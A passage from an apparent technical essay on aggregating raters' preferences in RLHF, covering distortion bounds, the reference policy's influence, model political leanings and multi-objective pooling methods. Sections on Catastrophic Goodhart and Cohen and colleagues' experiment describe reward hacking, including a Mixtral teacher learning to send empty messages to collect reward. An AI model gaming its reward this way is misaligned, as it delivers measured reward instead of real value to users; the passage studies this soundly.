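Distortion, like Nash welfare, depends on where zero utility is set. In the population with a hidden favourite, nearly everyone's utility is close to zero whatever the model outputs, and finding *a* would raise average utility by only 0.015. If the same users' utilities ran from 0.5 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, with s doubled to keep their choices the same, the ratio would be 1.01.

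### What a KL penalty changes

Gölz and colleagues then require the policy to stay within a given KL divergence of the reference. They prove that this is equivalent to penalizing the divergence, in the sense that any policy optimal under the penalty is also optimal among policies no further from the reference. Nash learning's distortion guarantee of D(s) still holds, measured against the best policy within the same distance. RLHF loses its guarantee, and its distortion can grow exponentially in s.

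Here is a version of their example with s = 5:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 97% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 3% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Wins against c | 3.2% | 3.6% | |

Suppose raters see c about 150 times as often as a or b. The fitted rewards then depend almost entirely on how each response does against c, and b gets a higher reward than a. In a direct comparison a would beat b 71% of the time, but raters rarely see that pair. Ranking b above a does no harm if the policy can move to c, which is the best response. But if the reference gives a and b about half the time each and almost never gives c, the penalty keeps the policy away from c, and training moves the policy to b instead of a. Users then get less than a sixth of the average utility that a would give them. For a similar population at s = 10, they would get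 about 1/600 of it.

The result can be even worse when the sampling of one response in a pair depends on the other. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion then has no upper limit for a given s.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses raters compare and those the reference model gives. (Haghtalab worked on both papers.) Over a representative range of penalties, the distortion of RLHF with bounded rewards grows roughly in proportion to s·B, where B bounds the logarithm of how much more or less often a response appears in the comparisons than in the reference model's output. With no mismatch, this form of RLHF matches the best possible distortion up to a constant factor. In a summary for general readers, they call the loss relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

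The exponential result is therefore more a warning about data collection than an argument against rewards. A developer can avoid much of the problem by asking raters to compare the reference model's own responses. Reusing comparisons of another model's responses may bring the problem back.

### Asking raters for more

A developer has to detect that raters disagree before measuring how strongly they do. If a population is split 60–40, three raters drawn from it will be unanimous 28% of the time, and ten will be unanimous less than 1% of the time. A developer needs about 200 raters to tell a 57% majority from an even split.

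Research on evaluating models gives some idea of the numbers in practice. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, note that developers often collect only three to five ratings per item. They resampled ratings from a dataset in which 123 people had all judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, and randomly changed 30% of one simulated model's ratings. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings that would reveal this model as worse:

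| What the test compares | Total ratings needed | Best division |
|---|---|---|
| Each conversation's majority label | 5,000 | 125 conversations, 40 raters each |
| Each conversation's distribution of ratings | 1,000 | 10 conversations, 100 raters each |

On a dataset of toxic comments, 10 to 20 raters per comment were enough for the same measures of the distribution. An earlier study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology recommended more than ten raters, as covered in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item can make results more reproducible without raising the total number of ratings. All these studies concern ratings of single items used to evaluate models, so the numbers may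 differ for the comparisons used in training.

More raters give a better estimate of the vote share, but if each rater answers only once, the share can't distinguish a population that mildly agrees from one that is strongly divided. Asking each rater the same question twice makes it possible to tell them apart. If raters answer independently each time, they repeat their first answer 94% of the time in the population where 60% prefer y by 3 and 40% prefer y′ by 6, but only 51% of the time in the population where everyone prefers y by 0.29.

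Even then, the average reward difference can remain unclear. Suppose 58.7% of raters prefer y by 3.26 and 41.3% prefer y′ by 4. Then y again wins 57% of comparisons, and raters again repeat their answer 94% of the time, but the average reward difference is +0.26 instead of −0.6. Real raters may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make every preference look strong.

Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can identify the whole distribution of preferences if rewards are linear in known features and some further conditions hold. A developer could then apply any welfare function, including Nash welfare. Under these conditions, a rater's answer about one pair gives information about other pairs, which my two-response example rules out.

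Asking raters for the best of three responses also helps. Halpern and colleagues cite a result that such choices identify preferences almost completely under suitable conditions. In the running example, raters would pick C 19% of the time, not the 39% that a single fitted reward implies, and this gap would alert the developer to the hidden disagreement.

The time a rater takes to choose may also help, since it can indicate how strong her preference is. Recording it takes no extra effort, but the time also depends on how long the responses are and how fast she reads.

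Collecting more comparisons from each person improves the result only if the pooling rule takes into account which comparisons came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to RLHF and Nash learning when each user makes several comparisons. Both rules add up the wins for each pair and ignore who chose what.

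## How much say does the reference policy have?

The fine-tuned policy would depend partly on the reference policy even if a developer knew exactly how strongly every rater felt. KL-penalised training multiplies the exponentiated reward by the reference policy, which no rater chose.

### The price of an unlikely response

Suppose the reference gives one response 1% of the time and another 60%. By the odds formula, the unlikely response draws level only if its reward is higher by β ln 60, or about 4.1β. Whether that is a high price depends on β:

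| β | Reward advantage needed | Comparisons the unlikely response would win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 0.041 | 51% |

In the running example, the averaged reward puts the compromise C ahead of A at every β, but only because the reference is uniform. With a reference of (0.60, 0.39, 0.01), the policy at β = 1 would give C 2% of the time instead of 49%. C would overtake A only if β fell below 0.08.

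We can also think of the reference as an extra rater whose reward for y is β log π_ref(y). At β = 0.1, this rater's reward for the 60% response is 0.41 higher than for the 1% response. A group with 5% of the weight would need a reward gap of 8.2 in the other direction to cancel that difference on its own.

Long texts can need a larger reward advantage to overcome the reference, because a text's probability is a product over its tokens. Suppose two answers have 200 tokens each, and the reference gives each token of the first answer 10% less probability than the matching token of the second. The first answer then needs a reward advantage of 21β to become as likely as the second. At β = 0.1, raters would have to prefer it 89% of the time. This calculation compares individual texts, but users care more about kinds of answer, such as blunt or gentle ones. The reference may give two kinds fairly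 similar total probabilities when we add up all their wordings.

If the reference gives a response zero probability, no finite reward can make it appear. Language models rarely assign an exact zero, but a response can be so rare that training never samples it and therefore never rewards it.

Some developers set a target divergence from the reference instead of fixing the penalty weight β. Lambert describes how Ziegler and colleagues used a controller that raised β when the policy went past the target and lowered it when the policy fell short. With such a controller, multiplying every reward by ten would eventually multiply β by about ten too, leaving the reference's influence unchanged.

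### Whose views the reference contains

The reference is usually a model already trained to imitate demonstrations. Its probabilities therefore reflect the people who wrote the pretraining text and the demonstrations, as well as the developer who selected both.

Studies disagree about the political leaning of base models, which have had only pretraining. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) put questions from a large survey of American voters to the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. On a scale from −5 (strongly Democratic) to +5 (strongly Republican), the base models were mostly near the centre. These scores don't imply moderate views, because the base models gave liberal and conservative answers in nearly equal numbers. The tuned versions were 1.0 to 3.4 points further left, close to the average strong Democrat.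 But in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), which used different questions, a base model already took the position of very liberal Democrats on 82% of political questions.

A model can also match a population's average opinion without matching its variety. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, had three pairs of base and post-trained models answer 59 survey questions about economics in the role of members of the public. Matching the real distribution of answers would require moving 25% to 27% of the base models' probability, compared with 37% to 46% for the post-trained models. The base models were still not accurate by this measure, since giving every answer equal probability would also have an error of 27%, but they did much better than this baseline on a measure that gives credit for near misses. The base models shrank the differences between demographic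 groups to about 70% of their true size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them.

These comparisons treat post-training as a single step. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured models' stances throughout training and found that demonstrations had the largest effect. They trained Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models on one of two popular sets of demonstrations, WildChat or Alpaca, then asked them about topics such as immigration and abortion. A small Llama model trained on WildChat took a neutral stance on immigration 38 percentage points more often, with most of the rise in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca became 15 points more supportive of immigration.

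The "writer" of a demonstration may be another company's model. WildChat, for example, consists of people's conversations with GPT-3.5, which tended to answer such questions neutrally. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can pick up a preference for one group's opinions from another model's outputs, even if the training text contains no explicit opinion questions.

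In *Whose Norms?* (2026), instruction tuning made Llama more likely to put personal preferences above cultural norms, and DeepSeek and Mistral less likely. Some patterns barely change. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) measured how much expertise models' answers showed when prompts mentioned different demographic groups, and the groups ranked in largely the same order before and after tuning.

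### How much preference training changes

Bhatia and colleagues trained their models on demonstrations and then on UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset. Across three topics, the largest change in the probability of any stance during this second stage was 13 points with DPO, 20 with PPO and 27 with SimPO, which has no reference policy. They describe these changes as minimal, although 27 points is larger than some of the changes from training on demonstrations. The ordering is consistent with the reference policy limiting change in DPO and PPO, but the three methods also differ in other ways.

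Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes mainly to UltraFeedback's preferred and rejected responses, which usually take similar stances and so provide little information about which stance raters want. The rewards are then nearly equal, and the reference policy's odds change little. When they built a dataset in which the two responses clearly differed in stance, preference training did change the models' values.

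Liu and colleagues tested this more directly. They took survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers, and trained eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B on demonstrations with different mixtures of the two. The copies ranged from almost always giving the Republican answer to almost always giving the Democratic one. The researchers then trained each copy again on a new mixture:

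- With a second round of demonstrations, every copy became balanced when the new mixture was between 40% and 60% Democratic, whatever its starting point.
- With DPO, a balanced mixture left each copy close to where it started. Copies with extreme preferences became balanced only when a clear majority of the new data opposed their preference.

The odds formula predicts the DPO result. Evenly split comparisons imply equal rewards, and equal rewards leave the reference policy's odds unchanged. If the reference favours one answer by 99 to 1 and β = 0.1, the other answer must win 61% of comparisons before the two become equally likely. A developer who collects balanced preferences may therefore still get a one-sided model.

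Demonstrations have a different problem. Liu and colleagues found that, on questions the training data covered, models gave the larger group's answer even more often than that group's share of the data would predict, so a reference trained on a 70–30 mixture may be more one-sided than the people whose answers it imitates. Letting the model reason before answering reduced this exaggeration.

### Protection against a wrong reward

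*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a strong reference can fail to limit the damage from errors in the reward, which is the usual argument for having one. The paper writes the learned reward as true utility plus an error. Whether the protection fails depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

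Here is an example of the mechanism. Suppose the reference's responses earn a reward above t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1, and that the high rewards are all errors. Their average reward is 1.5. Training now raises the probability of rewards above some large t to 10/t and otherwise leaves the relative probabilities alone. The average reward rises above 10, because a fraction 10/t of the responses earn more than t each. The larger t is, the less this costs:

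| t | Probability of a reward above t, before | After | KL divergence | KL divergence if the tail were e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the model behaves like the reference 99.999% of the time, so users gain almost nothing from training, although the measured reward has risen more than sixfold. With the light tail in the final column, extreme rewards are so rare that making them more common still incurs a large KL penalty. For a heavy-tailed reward, the constant Z in the formula for the best policy is infinite at every β, so no best policy exists.

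Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, lowering β raises utility without limit. In the two open reward models they tested, the rewards mostly looked light-tailed. They then searched for text that would get an undeservedly high reward from the larger model. Producing the highest-reward text they found in 1% of outputs would add 13 nats of KL divergence (nats are the units when logarithms are natural) and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of all possible text, so it can't rule out rare extreme errors. Independence is also doubtful, since in earlier experiments training too hard on a reward model lowered true utility, even though reward models appear light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works.

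Averaging several groups' rewards doesn't generally solve the problem, because one heavy-tailed error can dominate the average even if its group has a small weight. The linear pool limits the damage to that group's share of the output. A developer can also cap the rewards, as Wang and colleagues do with their log-sigmoid transformation.

### When the reference is an imitation

A cap on rewards doesn't help if the reference is unreliable. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, consider a reference that learned to imitate people the developer trusts. Suppose these people never take some action, but the imitator, which has seen only a sample of their behaviour, gives it a probability of 0.1%. A policy that matches the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people.

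The gap matters most in new situations. Suppose an event occurs for the first time, and all the earlier data fit two hypotheses equally well: people will carry on as usual, or they will now switch to some simple new behaviour. A careful Bayesian imitator prefers the first hypothesis because it is simpler, but if the switch takes only 20 more bits to describe, the imitator must still give it about 2^(−20) times as much weight. A policy can therefore adopt the new behaviour for a one-off penalty of about 14 nats, however long the behaviour continues. Training can favour this if the behaviour earns a high reward.

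Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly. The proof concerns an idealised imitator that no computer could run, so they also tested a real model, Mixtral. Mixtral played a teacher in a conversation and earned a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited the total divergence in each conversation to 10 or 20 nats.

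The teacher learned to send empty messages, which usually led to empty replies that counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty messages, after which the base model was also likely to send more. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better than the trained model's in 85% of comparisons at a budget of 10 nats and 89% at 20. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the teacher sent empty messages at least as often, although the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token. The experiment shows how little divergence a policy needs to switch to a simple behaviour, but doesn't test their claim that the highest-reward behaviours of very capable systems would be simple.

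One proposal is a more cautious reference that gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any reasonably plausible model of the trusted people. With high probability, this reference never gives an action more probability than those people would. Its probabilities add up to less than one, and the system asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute this reference for a large language model.

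### Several reference models

A developer who doesn't trust any one reference can penalise distance from several. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) solves this problem for both directions of the KL divergence. With the usual direction, Σ_i α_i KL(π ‖ π_ref,i), and weights α_i that sum to one, the best policy is

π*(y) ∝ exp( r(y)/β ) · Π_i π_ref,i(y)^(α_i).

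This is the ordinary formula, except that a geometric pool of the references replaces the single reference. (The paper writes γ for 1/β.) Vojnović's networks use the same substitution. Each reference can veto a response by giving it zero probability, much as in the cautious reference that Cohen and colleagues propose. The geometric pool rescales the remaining probabilities, whereas their proposal uses the leftover probability to ask for help.

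The other direction, Σ_i α_i KL(π_ref,i ‖ π), leads to the arithmetic mean of the references and a different formula:

π*(y) = β · Σ_i α_i π_ref,i(y) / (λ − r(y)).

The constant λ is larger than any reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. A response now needs support from only one reference. Here are the results for the running example's averaged rewards and two equally weighted references:

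| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Reference 2 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| Usual direction, β = 1 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Other direction, β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Usual direction, β = 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Other direction, β = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.88 |

At β = 1, A ranks first in the usual direction because the first reference gives C a low probability. In the other direction, C ranks first because the second reference gives it a high enough probability. At β = 0.1, the reward matters more and C ranks first in both directions. B's probability is about 1 in 70,000 in the usual direction but 2% in the other, because there it shrinks in proportion to β rather than exponentially.

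Changing the direction also breaks the link between averaged rewards and geometric pooling. If π_i is the best policy for group i's reward with a single reference, rearranging the new formula gives

1/π*(y) = Σ_i w_i/π_i(y) − c/π_ref(y),

where c is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This is a corrected harmonic mean of the group policies. The other direction also has no term for a response that every reference gives zero probability, so the penalty doesn't forbid such a response, and the formulas apply only to responses that some reference gives.

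Using several reference models includes more people's views in the starting point, but the developer still has to choose the models, their weights and the direction of the penalty. The paper has no experiments on how these choices affect real users.

### Training without the penalty

The formula for the best policy no longer applies when a recipe drops the KL penalty, as many with verifiable rewards do. If a program gives every correct answer a reward of 1, any policy that always answers correctly is optimal, however it divides its probability among the correct answers. The starting model affects this division only through the path that training takes.

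Algorithms that maximise the same objective from the same start can take different paths. Suppose a model starts with probabilities of 40% and 10% for two correct answers and 50% for a wrong one. An algorithm that repeatedly multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of its reward and rescales will keep the odds between the correct answers at 4 to 1. Ordinary gradient ascent on a separate score for each answer favours the more probable correct answer, because each score changes in proportion to its answer's current probability. By the time the model is right 99% of the time, the odds have grown to about 30 to 1.

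Sampling makes the result depend on the starting model in another way. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, generates several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are the same, the model learns nothing from them. This may help explain why no mixture of data restored balance to some of Liu and colleagues' one-sided models when the training included GRPO.

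Models trained without a penalty don't necessarily move far from the starting model. In a GRPO run that Lambert shows, with β = 0 on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2, the reward kept climbing over about a million episodes, while the divergence rose at first and then fluctuated without continuing to climb. He also cites *RL's Razor*, a 2026 paper by Shenfeld and colleagues, which found that among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach ones close to the original model. The explanation is that the model learns from its own responses, so training mostly strengthens what it already does. How much a model forgot of its earlier skills closely tracked its divergence on the new task, with an R² of 0.96.

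The policy only tends to stay close to the starting model, and training can still collapse. When Lambert and his colleagues trained TMax, a model that carries out tasks in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out. According to Lambert, newer recipes for such agents instead limit the gap between the policy that generates the responses and the one being updated. This keeps each update reliable but doesn't limit the total distance from the starting model, since many small updates can add up.

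Most of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers. A model's overall divergence on such tasks doesn't show whether its answers to contested questions have changed, and rewarding correct code or mathematics doesn't directly push those answers in either direction.

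## What experiments with several reward sources show

If a developer trains one policy for each reward, the geometric pool of those policies is the best policy for the weighted average of the rewards. The developer could then change the weights for each user without training again. The pool is exactly optimal only when it is computed over whole responses and the policies are perfectly trained, so researchers have tried several approximations on real models. Most of their tests combine objectives such as correctness, format and safety, not the preferences of different people.

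### Multiplying next-token distributions

Shi and colleagues (2024) proposed multi-objective decoding, which pools models each trained on a single reward as they generate text. At each step, every model gives a probability for each possible next token. The method raises each probability to the power of its model's weight, multiplies the results across models, rescales the products to sum to one and draws a token. All the models then continue from the same text. Xiong and Singh point out that this needs no training beyond that of the single-reward models. But Lee and colleagues, whose MAESTRO method puts the desired weighting in the prompt, note that the models must share a vocabulary and must all run at every step.

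Rescaling at every token gives a different distribution from rescaling once over whole responses. Suppose each response in the running example has two tokens. A and B both start with token s, while C, the compromise, starts with t. Each group's policy starts with s 81% of the time and with t 19%, so pooling the first token leaves these probabilities unchanged. The groups disagree only about what follows s, and by then the model can no longer give C.

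| Geometric pool, β = 1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole responses | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Token by token, A and B share a first token | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Token by token, A and C share a first token | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.52 |

The groups' preferences are the same in every row. In the second row, the compromise gets no more probability than it would under linear pooling. In the third row, it gets slightly more than it would under whole-response pooling.

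The correct next-token probabilities have to anticipate later disagreement. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, derive them as

q(a | u) ∝ w(a | u) · Z(ua).

Let u be the text so far, and w(a | u) the product of the models' weighted probabilities for the next token a. Z(ua) is the sum of these products over every possible continuation after a. When A and B share a first token, w is 0.81 for s and 0.19 for t. Z is 1 after t, where the groups agree, but 0.24 after s, where they disagree. The correct weights are 0.81 × 0.24 = 0.194 for s and 0.19 for t, so C gets 49%.

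Multi-objective decoding leaves out Z. This makes no difference if Z is the same for every possible next token, but there is no general reason it should be. Computing Z for a long text would require summing over every possible continuation at every step. Tamine and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring complete responses that a model has already written, which lets them rank candidates but not generate new text from the pool.

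The same kind of sum is easy to compute for a single token. It equals 1 if the models give identical distributions and falls towards 0 as they diverge. Balsubramani (2026), in *Information from coincidences*, calculated it for GPT-2's next-token distributions under different prompts, with the small model Pythia-160M as a check. The linear pool's probabilities always add up to 1 before rescaling, so he measured disagreement by the gap between the two pools' totals. The gap separated sets of similar prompts from sets of diverse ones without any labelled training data.

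A developer could use this measure to find where in a text the choice of pool matters most. But the distributions in the GPT-2 test came from different prompts, not from groups of raters, so the test can't show which pool represents people better, even if one predicts the next token more accurately.

### Averaging the models' weights

Running several models at once takes a lot of compute. Ramé and colleagues (2023) proposed rewarded soups, which average the models' weights into a single network. This only approximates the geometric mean of the models' next-token probabilities, unless the models differ in just their final linear layer. The approximation works best when fine-tuning has changed the weights only a little.

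To see why, let θ_0 be the common starting weights, d_i the change that training on reward i makes, and z(θ) the network's logits, which are its log-probabilities for the next token up to a constant. For small changes,

z(θ_0 + d_i) ≈ z(θ_0) + J·d_i,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits at θ_0. Since the pooling weights w_i sum to one, averaging both sides gives

z(θ_0 + Σ_i w_i d_i) ≈ Σ_i w_i z(θ_0 + d_i).

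The averaged network's logits are then roughly the weighted average of the models' logits, so its next-token distribution is roughly the weighted geometric mean of theirs. It therefore approximates multi-objective decoding and, like that method, does not account for later disagreement among the models.

The approximation gets worse as training changes the weights more. Suppose a toy network has two weights, both starting at 1, and the log-odds of one token over another are their product. If training moves one copy to (1.2, 1) and the other to (1, 1.2), both have log-odds of 1.2, and the averaged network has 1.21. If training moves them to (4, 1) and (1, 4), both have log-odds of 4, but the averaged network has 6.25, so it is more confident than either copy.

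A later method, Bone Soups, trains each model on a mixture of rewards and then averages the models' parameters. With two rewards, one model might use reward weights of 70–30 and the other 30–70. To get a 60–40 policy, a developer would give the first model three quarters of the weight in the average, because 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. If averaging parameters gave an exact geometric pool of whole responses, the result would be the same policy as a 60–40 average of two single-reward models. The models in Bone Soups are probably more alike than single-reward models, which should bring their average closer to the exact pool.

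Lee and colleagues compared both methods with MAESTRO on LLaMA-2-7B. They evaluated each method at eleven weightings of two rewards, and averaged the results over five runs. These are the results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, a dataset of questions that includes many unsafe requests:

| Method | Average weighted reward | Weighted reward at the worst weighting | Training time, GPU hours |
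|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 0.98 | 0.29 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 1.12 | 0.41 | at least 18.8 |
| MAESTRO | 1.32 | 0.76 | 9.0 |

With humour in place of harmlessness, the average rewards were 1.00, 1.23 and 1.51. But on a summarisation task, Bone Soups scored 0.65, MAESTRO 0.60 and rewarded soups 0.33. Lee and colleagues explain that the two rewards for summaries, quality and faithfulness, were nearly independent, which left little to trade off. They did not test multi-objective decoding, so these results don't show how much rewarded soups lose by averaging weights instead of probabilities.

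Lee and colleagues also trained a separate model on the averaged reward for each of the eleven weightings, and they report that MAESTRO matched or exceeded these models. It could not have exceeded them if each had reached its optimum and been scored on the full training objective, because training on the averaged reward aims directly at the best policy for that weighting. But the researchers scored rewards without the KL penalty, so a model could also score higher by moving further from the reference. The comparison therefore shows which training method earned more reward under these conditions, but not which pooling rule is better.

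Scores can also depend on which reward models do the scoring. When Lee and colleagues rescored the same responses with reward models not used in training, MAESTRO stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context, which puts target reward values in the prompt, did much worse than before. The researchers suggest that Rewards-in-Context had fitted the original reward models rather than the objectives behind them.

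### Giving each reward the same spread

A developer who prefers to train one model on all the rewards must first put them on comparable scales, since a reward's scale acts as its weight. The reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO adds up each response's rewards and normalizes only the total, by subtracting the average total for the prompt and dividing by the standard deviation. A reward with a wide range can therefore dominate the total.

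GDPO, a 2026 variant that Liang and colleagues use as a baseline, standardises each reward separately before adding them, then standardises the total. Suppose a model writes four answers, and the developer rewards correctness with 1 point and length with 4:

| Answer | Correctness | Length | Training signal, summed rewards | Training signal, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and long | 1 | 4 | 1.21 | 1.41 |
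| Correct and short | 1 | 0 | −0.73 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 4 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 0 | 0 | −1.21 | −1.41 |

With summed rewards, training discourages the correct short answer and encourages the wrong long one. GDPO treats the two equally.

GDPO's weights also change from prompt to prompt. If half of the answers are correct, the standard deviation of the correctness reward is 0.5, so standardising doubles the reward. If only one answer in sixteen is correct, the standard deviation is 0.24, so standardising roughly quadruples it. If all the answers are correct or all are wrong, correctness has no effect on that prompt. GDPO therefore doesn't correspond to a geometric pool with fixed weights, even if training reaches its optimum.

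### Mixing policies instead of rewards

Liang and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't combine rewards before training. Their method, PRISM, described earlier, combines a policy for each reward with a negative policy for failures. To save memory, all the policies share one network, and a short learned prefix selects the policy. At each token, PRISM takes a weighted sum of the reward policies' logits and subtracts a small multiple of the negative policy's logits. It uses this mixture both during and after training.

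They compared PRISM with three ways of combining rewards in GRPO: adding them, multiplying them and GDPO. The science test rewarded correct answers and a required format, in which the model had to put its reasoning and its final answer in separate marked sections. After training on one set of multiple-choice questions, they tested the models on two others, ScienceQA and the harder GPQA. The overall score averages three percentages on each test, for format, accuracy, and answers that are both correct and well formatted. Here are the overall scores, with format and accuracy averaged over the two tests:

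| Model and method | Overall | Format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, untrained | 16.1 | 0.0 | 48.2 |
| Summed rewards | 41.4 | 45.5 | 48.7 |
| Multiplied rewards | 44.4 | 51.0 | 49.7 |
| GDPO | 45.0 | 53.4 | 48.1 |
| PRISM | 62.7 | 88.3 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 43.6 | 46.3 | 57.9 |
| Summed rewards | 68.7 | 93.9 | 56.7 |
| Multiplied rewards | 67.6 | 92.2 | 56.4 |
| GDPO | 68.0 | 92.9 | 56.4 |
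| PRISM | 69.3 | 93.6 | 58.0 |

"Untrained" here means before this round of training.

PRISM's large lead over GDPO on the DeepSeek model comes mostly from formatting. Of the 17.8-point overall lead, the format column accounts for 11.6 points, the combined measure for 5.0, and the accuracy column for only 1.1. The combined measure's 5.0 points also come almost entirely from formatting, because well-formatted answers were correct about equally often with both methods (72% for each on ScienceQA, and 35% for PRISM and 33% for GDPO on GPQA).

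On Qwen2.5-3B, every method taught the model the format, and PRISM's lead over summed rewards shrank to 0.6 points, though that lead does come from accuracy. All four methods lowered the model's accuracy on GPQA, from 33.9% to 31.9% with PRISM and to between 28.8% and 29.9% with the others. GPQA has 448 four-option questions, so guessing gives 25%, and a score near 30% has a standard error of about two points, which means differences this small could be chance.

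Liang and colleagues report their second-largest gain for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with an overall score of 71.3 for PRISM and 63.3 for GDPO. However, the GPQA average used in PRISM's overall score is 58.5, while the percentages in the same row average 47.6. With the corrected average, PRISM's overall score would be 65.9, and its lead over GDPO would be 2.6 points instead of 8.0.

The results on other tasks were closer. When Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to be helpful and harmless, PRISM averaged 3.41 on the Alpaca test set, compared with 3.26 for summed rewards. The three ways of combining rewards scored within 0.06 of one another on Alpaca and almost identically on two other test sets.

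### Where PRISM's gain comes from

With the same weights, reference and penalty, averaging rewards and geometrically pooling the policies have the same optimum, so mixing policies can't by itself explain why PRISM scores higher. In the science test, correctness and format don't conflict. Even without a penalty, a correct answer in the required format therefore gets the highest possible reward whether the developer adds the rewards, multiplies them or uses separate policies. A method that produces fewer such answers hasn't finished learning, or hasn't generalised to the test questions.

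Liang and colleagues found support for this explanation when they trained Qwen2.5-3B to call software functions, with rewards for correctness, format and length. PRISM came close to its best performance after about 3,000 steps, while the other methods needed more than 6,000 to approach theirs. Since every run stopped at 6,000 steps, longer training might have narrowed the gap. PRISM also does more computation per step, because three rewards require four sets of logits for every token.

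Separate policies may speed up learning because each reward has its own prefix to adjust, so fewer updates pull in opposite directions. The separation is only partial, since every reward still updates the shared network. (The negative policy changes only its own prefix.) When Liang and colleagues replaced the separate reward policies with a single one, the results for tool use got slightly worse:

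| Tool use, Qwen2.5-3B | Format | Accuracy by the training criterion | Accuracy by the benchmark's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed rewards | 64.4 | 27.8 | 51.3 |
| Multiplied rewards | 88.2 | 33.7 | 51.0 |
| GDPO | 93.8 | 36.4 | 52.1 |
| PRISM | 95.2 | 36.2 | 53.5 |
| PRISM, one policy for all rewards | 94.0 | 34.4 | 52.6 |
| PRISM, no negative policy | 94.9 | 34.8 | 52.8 |
| PRISM, training on each policy's own responses | 94.8 | 34.6 | 52.5 |

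The negative policy is another possible source of the gain, because it changes the optimum. Dividing by it has the same effect as subtracting a penalty from the reward for responses that do badly on any objective. Suppose, for simplicity, that the penalty is minus the lowest reward and the negative policy has a weight of 0.05, the value that Liang and colleagues use. Two responses score (1, 1) and (2, 0) on two equally weighted rewards. Their weighted sums are equal, but the penalty gives the balanced response an advantage of 0.05. At β = 0.1, the balanced response is therefore e^0.5 ≈ 1.6 times as likely as the other. PRISM thus adds a small max-min term to the average, but with a smoother measure of failure than the lowest reward.

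Removing the negative policy lowered accuracy by 1.5 points under the training criterion and 0.6 points under the benchmark's. Without it, PRISM still beat GDPO under the benchmark's criterion but fell behind under the training criterion. Each of the three changes had an effect of about this size, so the experiment doesn't show that any one component matters most. It also covers only tool use, so it can't show what produced the much larger gain in formatting on the DeepSeek model.

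The last row of the table concerns the difference between tokens and whole responses. PRISM mixes logits token by token, so combining policies that were each trained on their own responses would have the same problem as multi-objective decoding. PRISM instead trains each policy on text from the mixture, so the policy can learn how the mixture will continue after a given token. This may be why, of the three altered versions in the table, the one trained on each policy's own responses had the lowest accuracy by the benchmark's criterion.

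### Rebuilding a model from its parts

Tamine and colleagues tested more directly whether trained models combine as the formulas predict. They wanted to measure how much each of nine preference datasets contributed to a model, which would normally require training on all 511 possible combinations. Their shortcut is to train one model per dataset and calculate what any combination would have produced:

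log π_S(y) = Σ_{i in S} log π_i(y) + (1 − |S|) log π_ref(y) + constant,

where S is the chosen set of datasets and |S| is the number of datasets in it. This is the logarithm of the earlier formula for rewards that a developer simply adds, so it describes a product and not a geometric mean.

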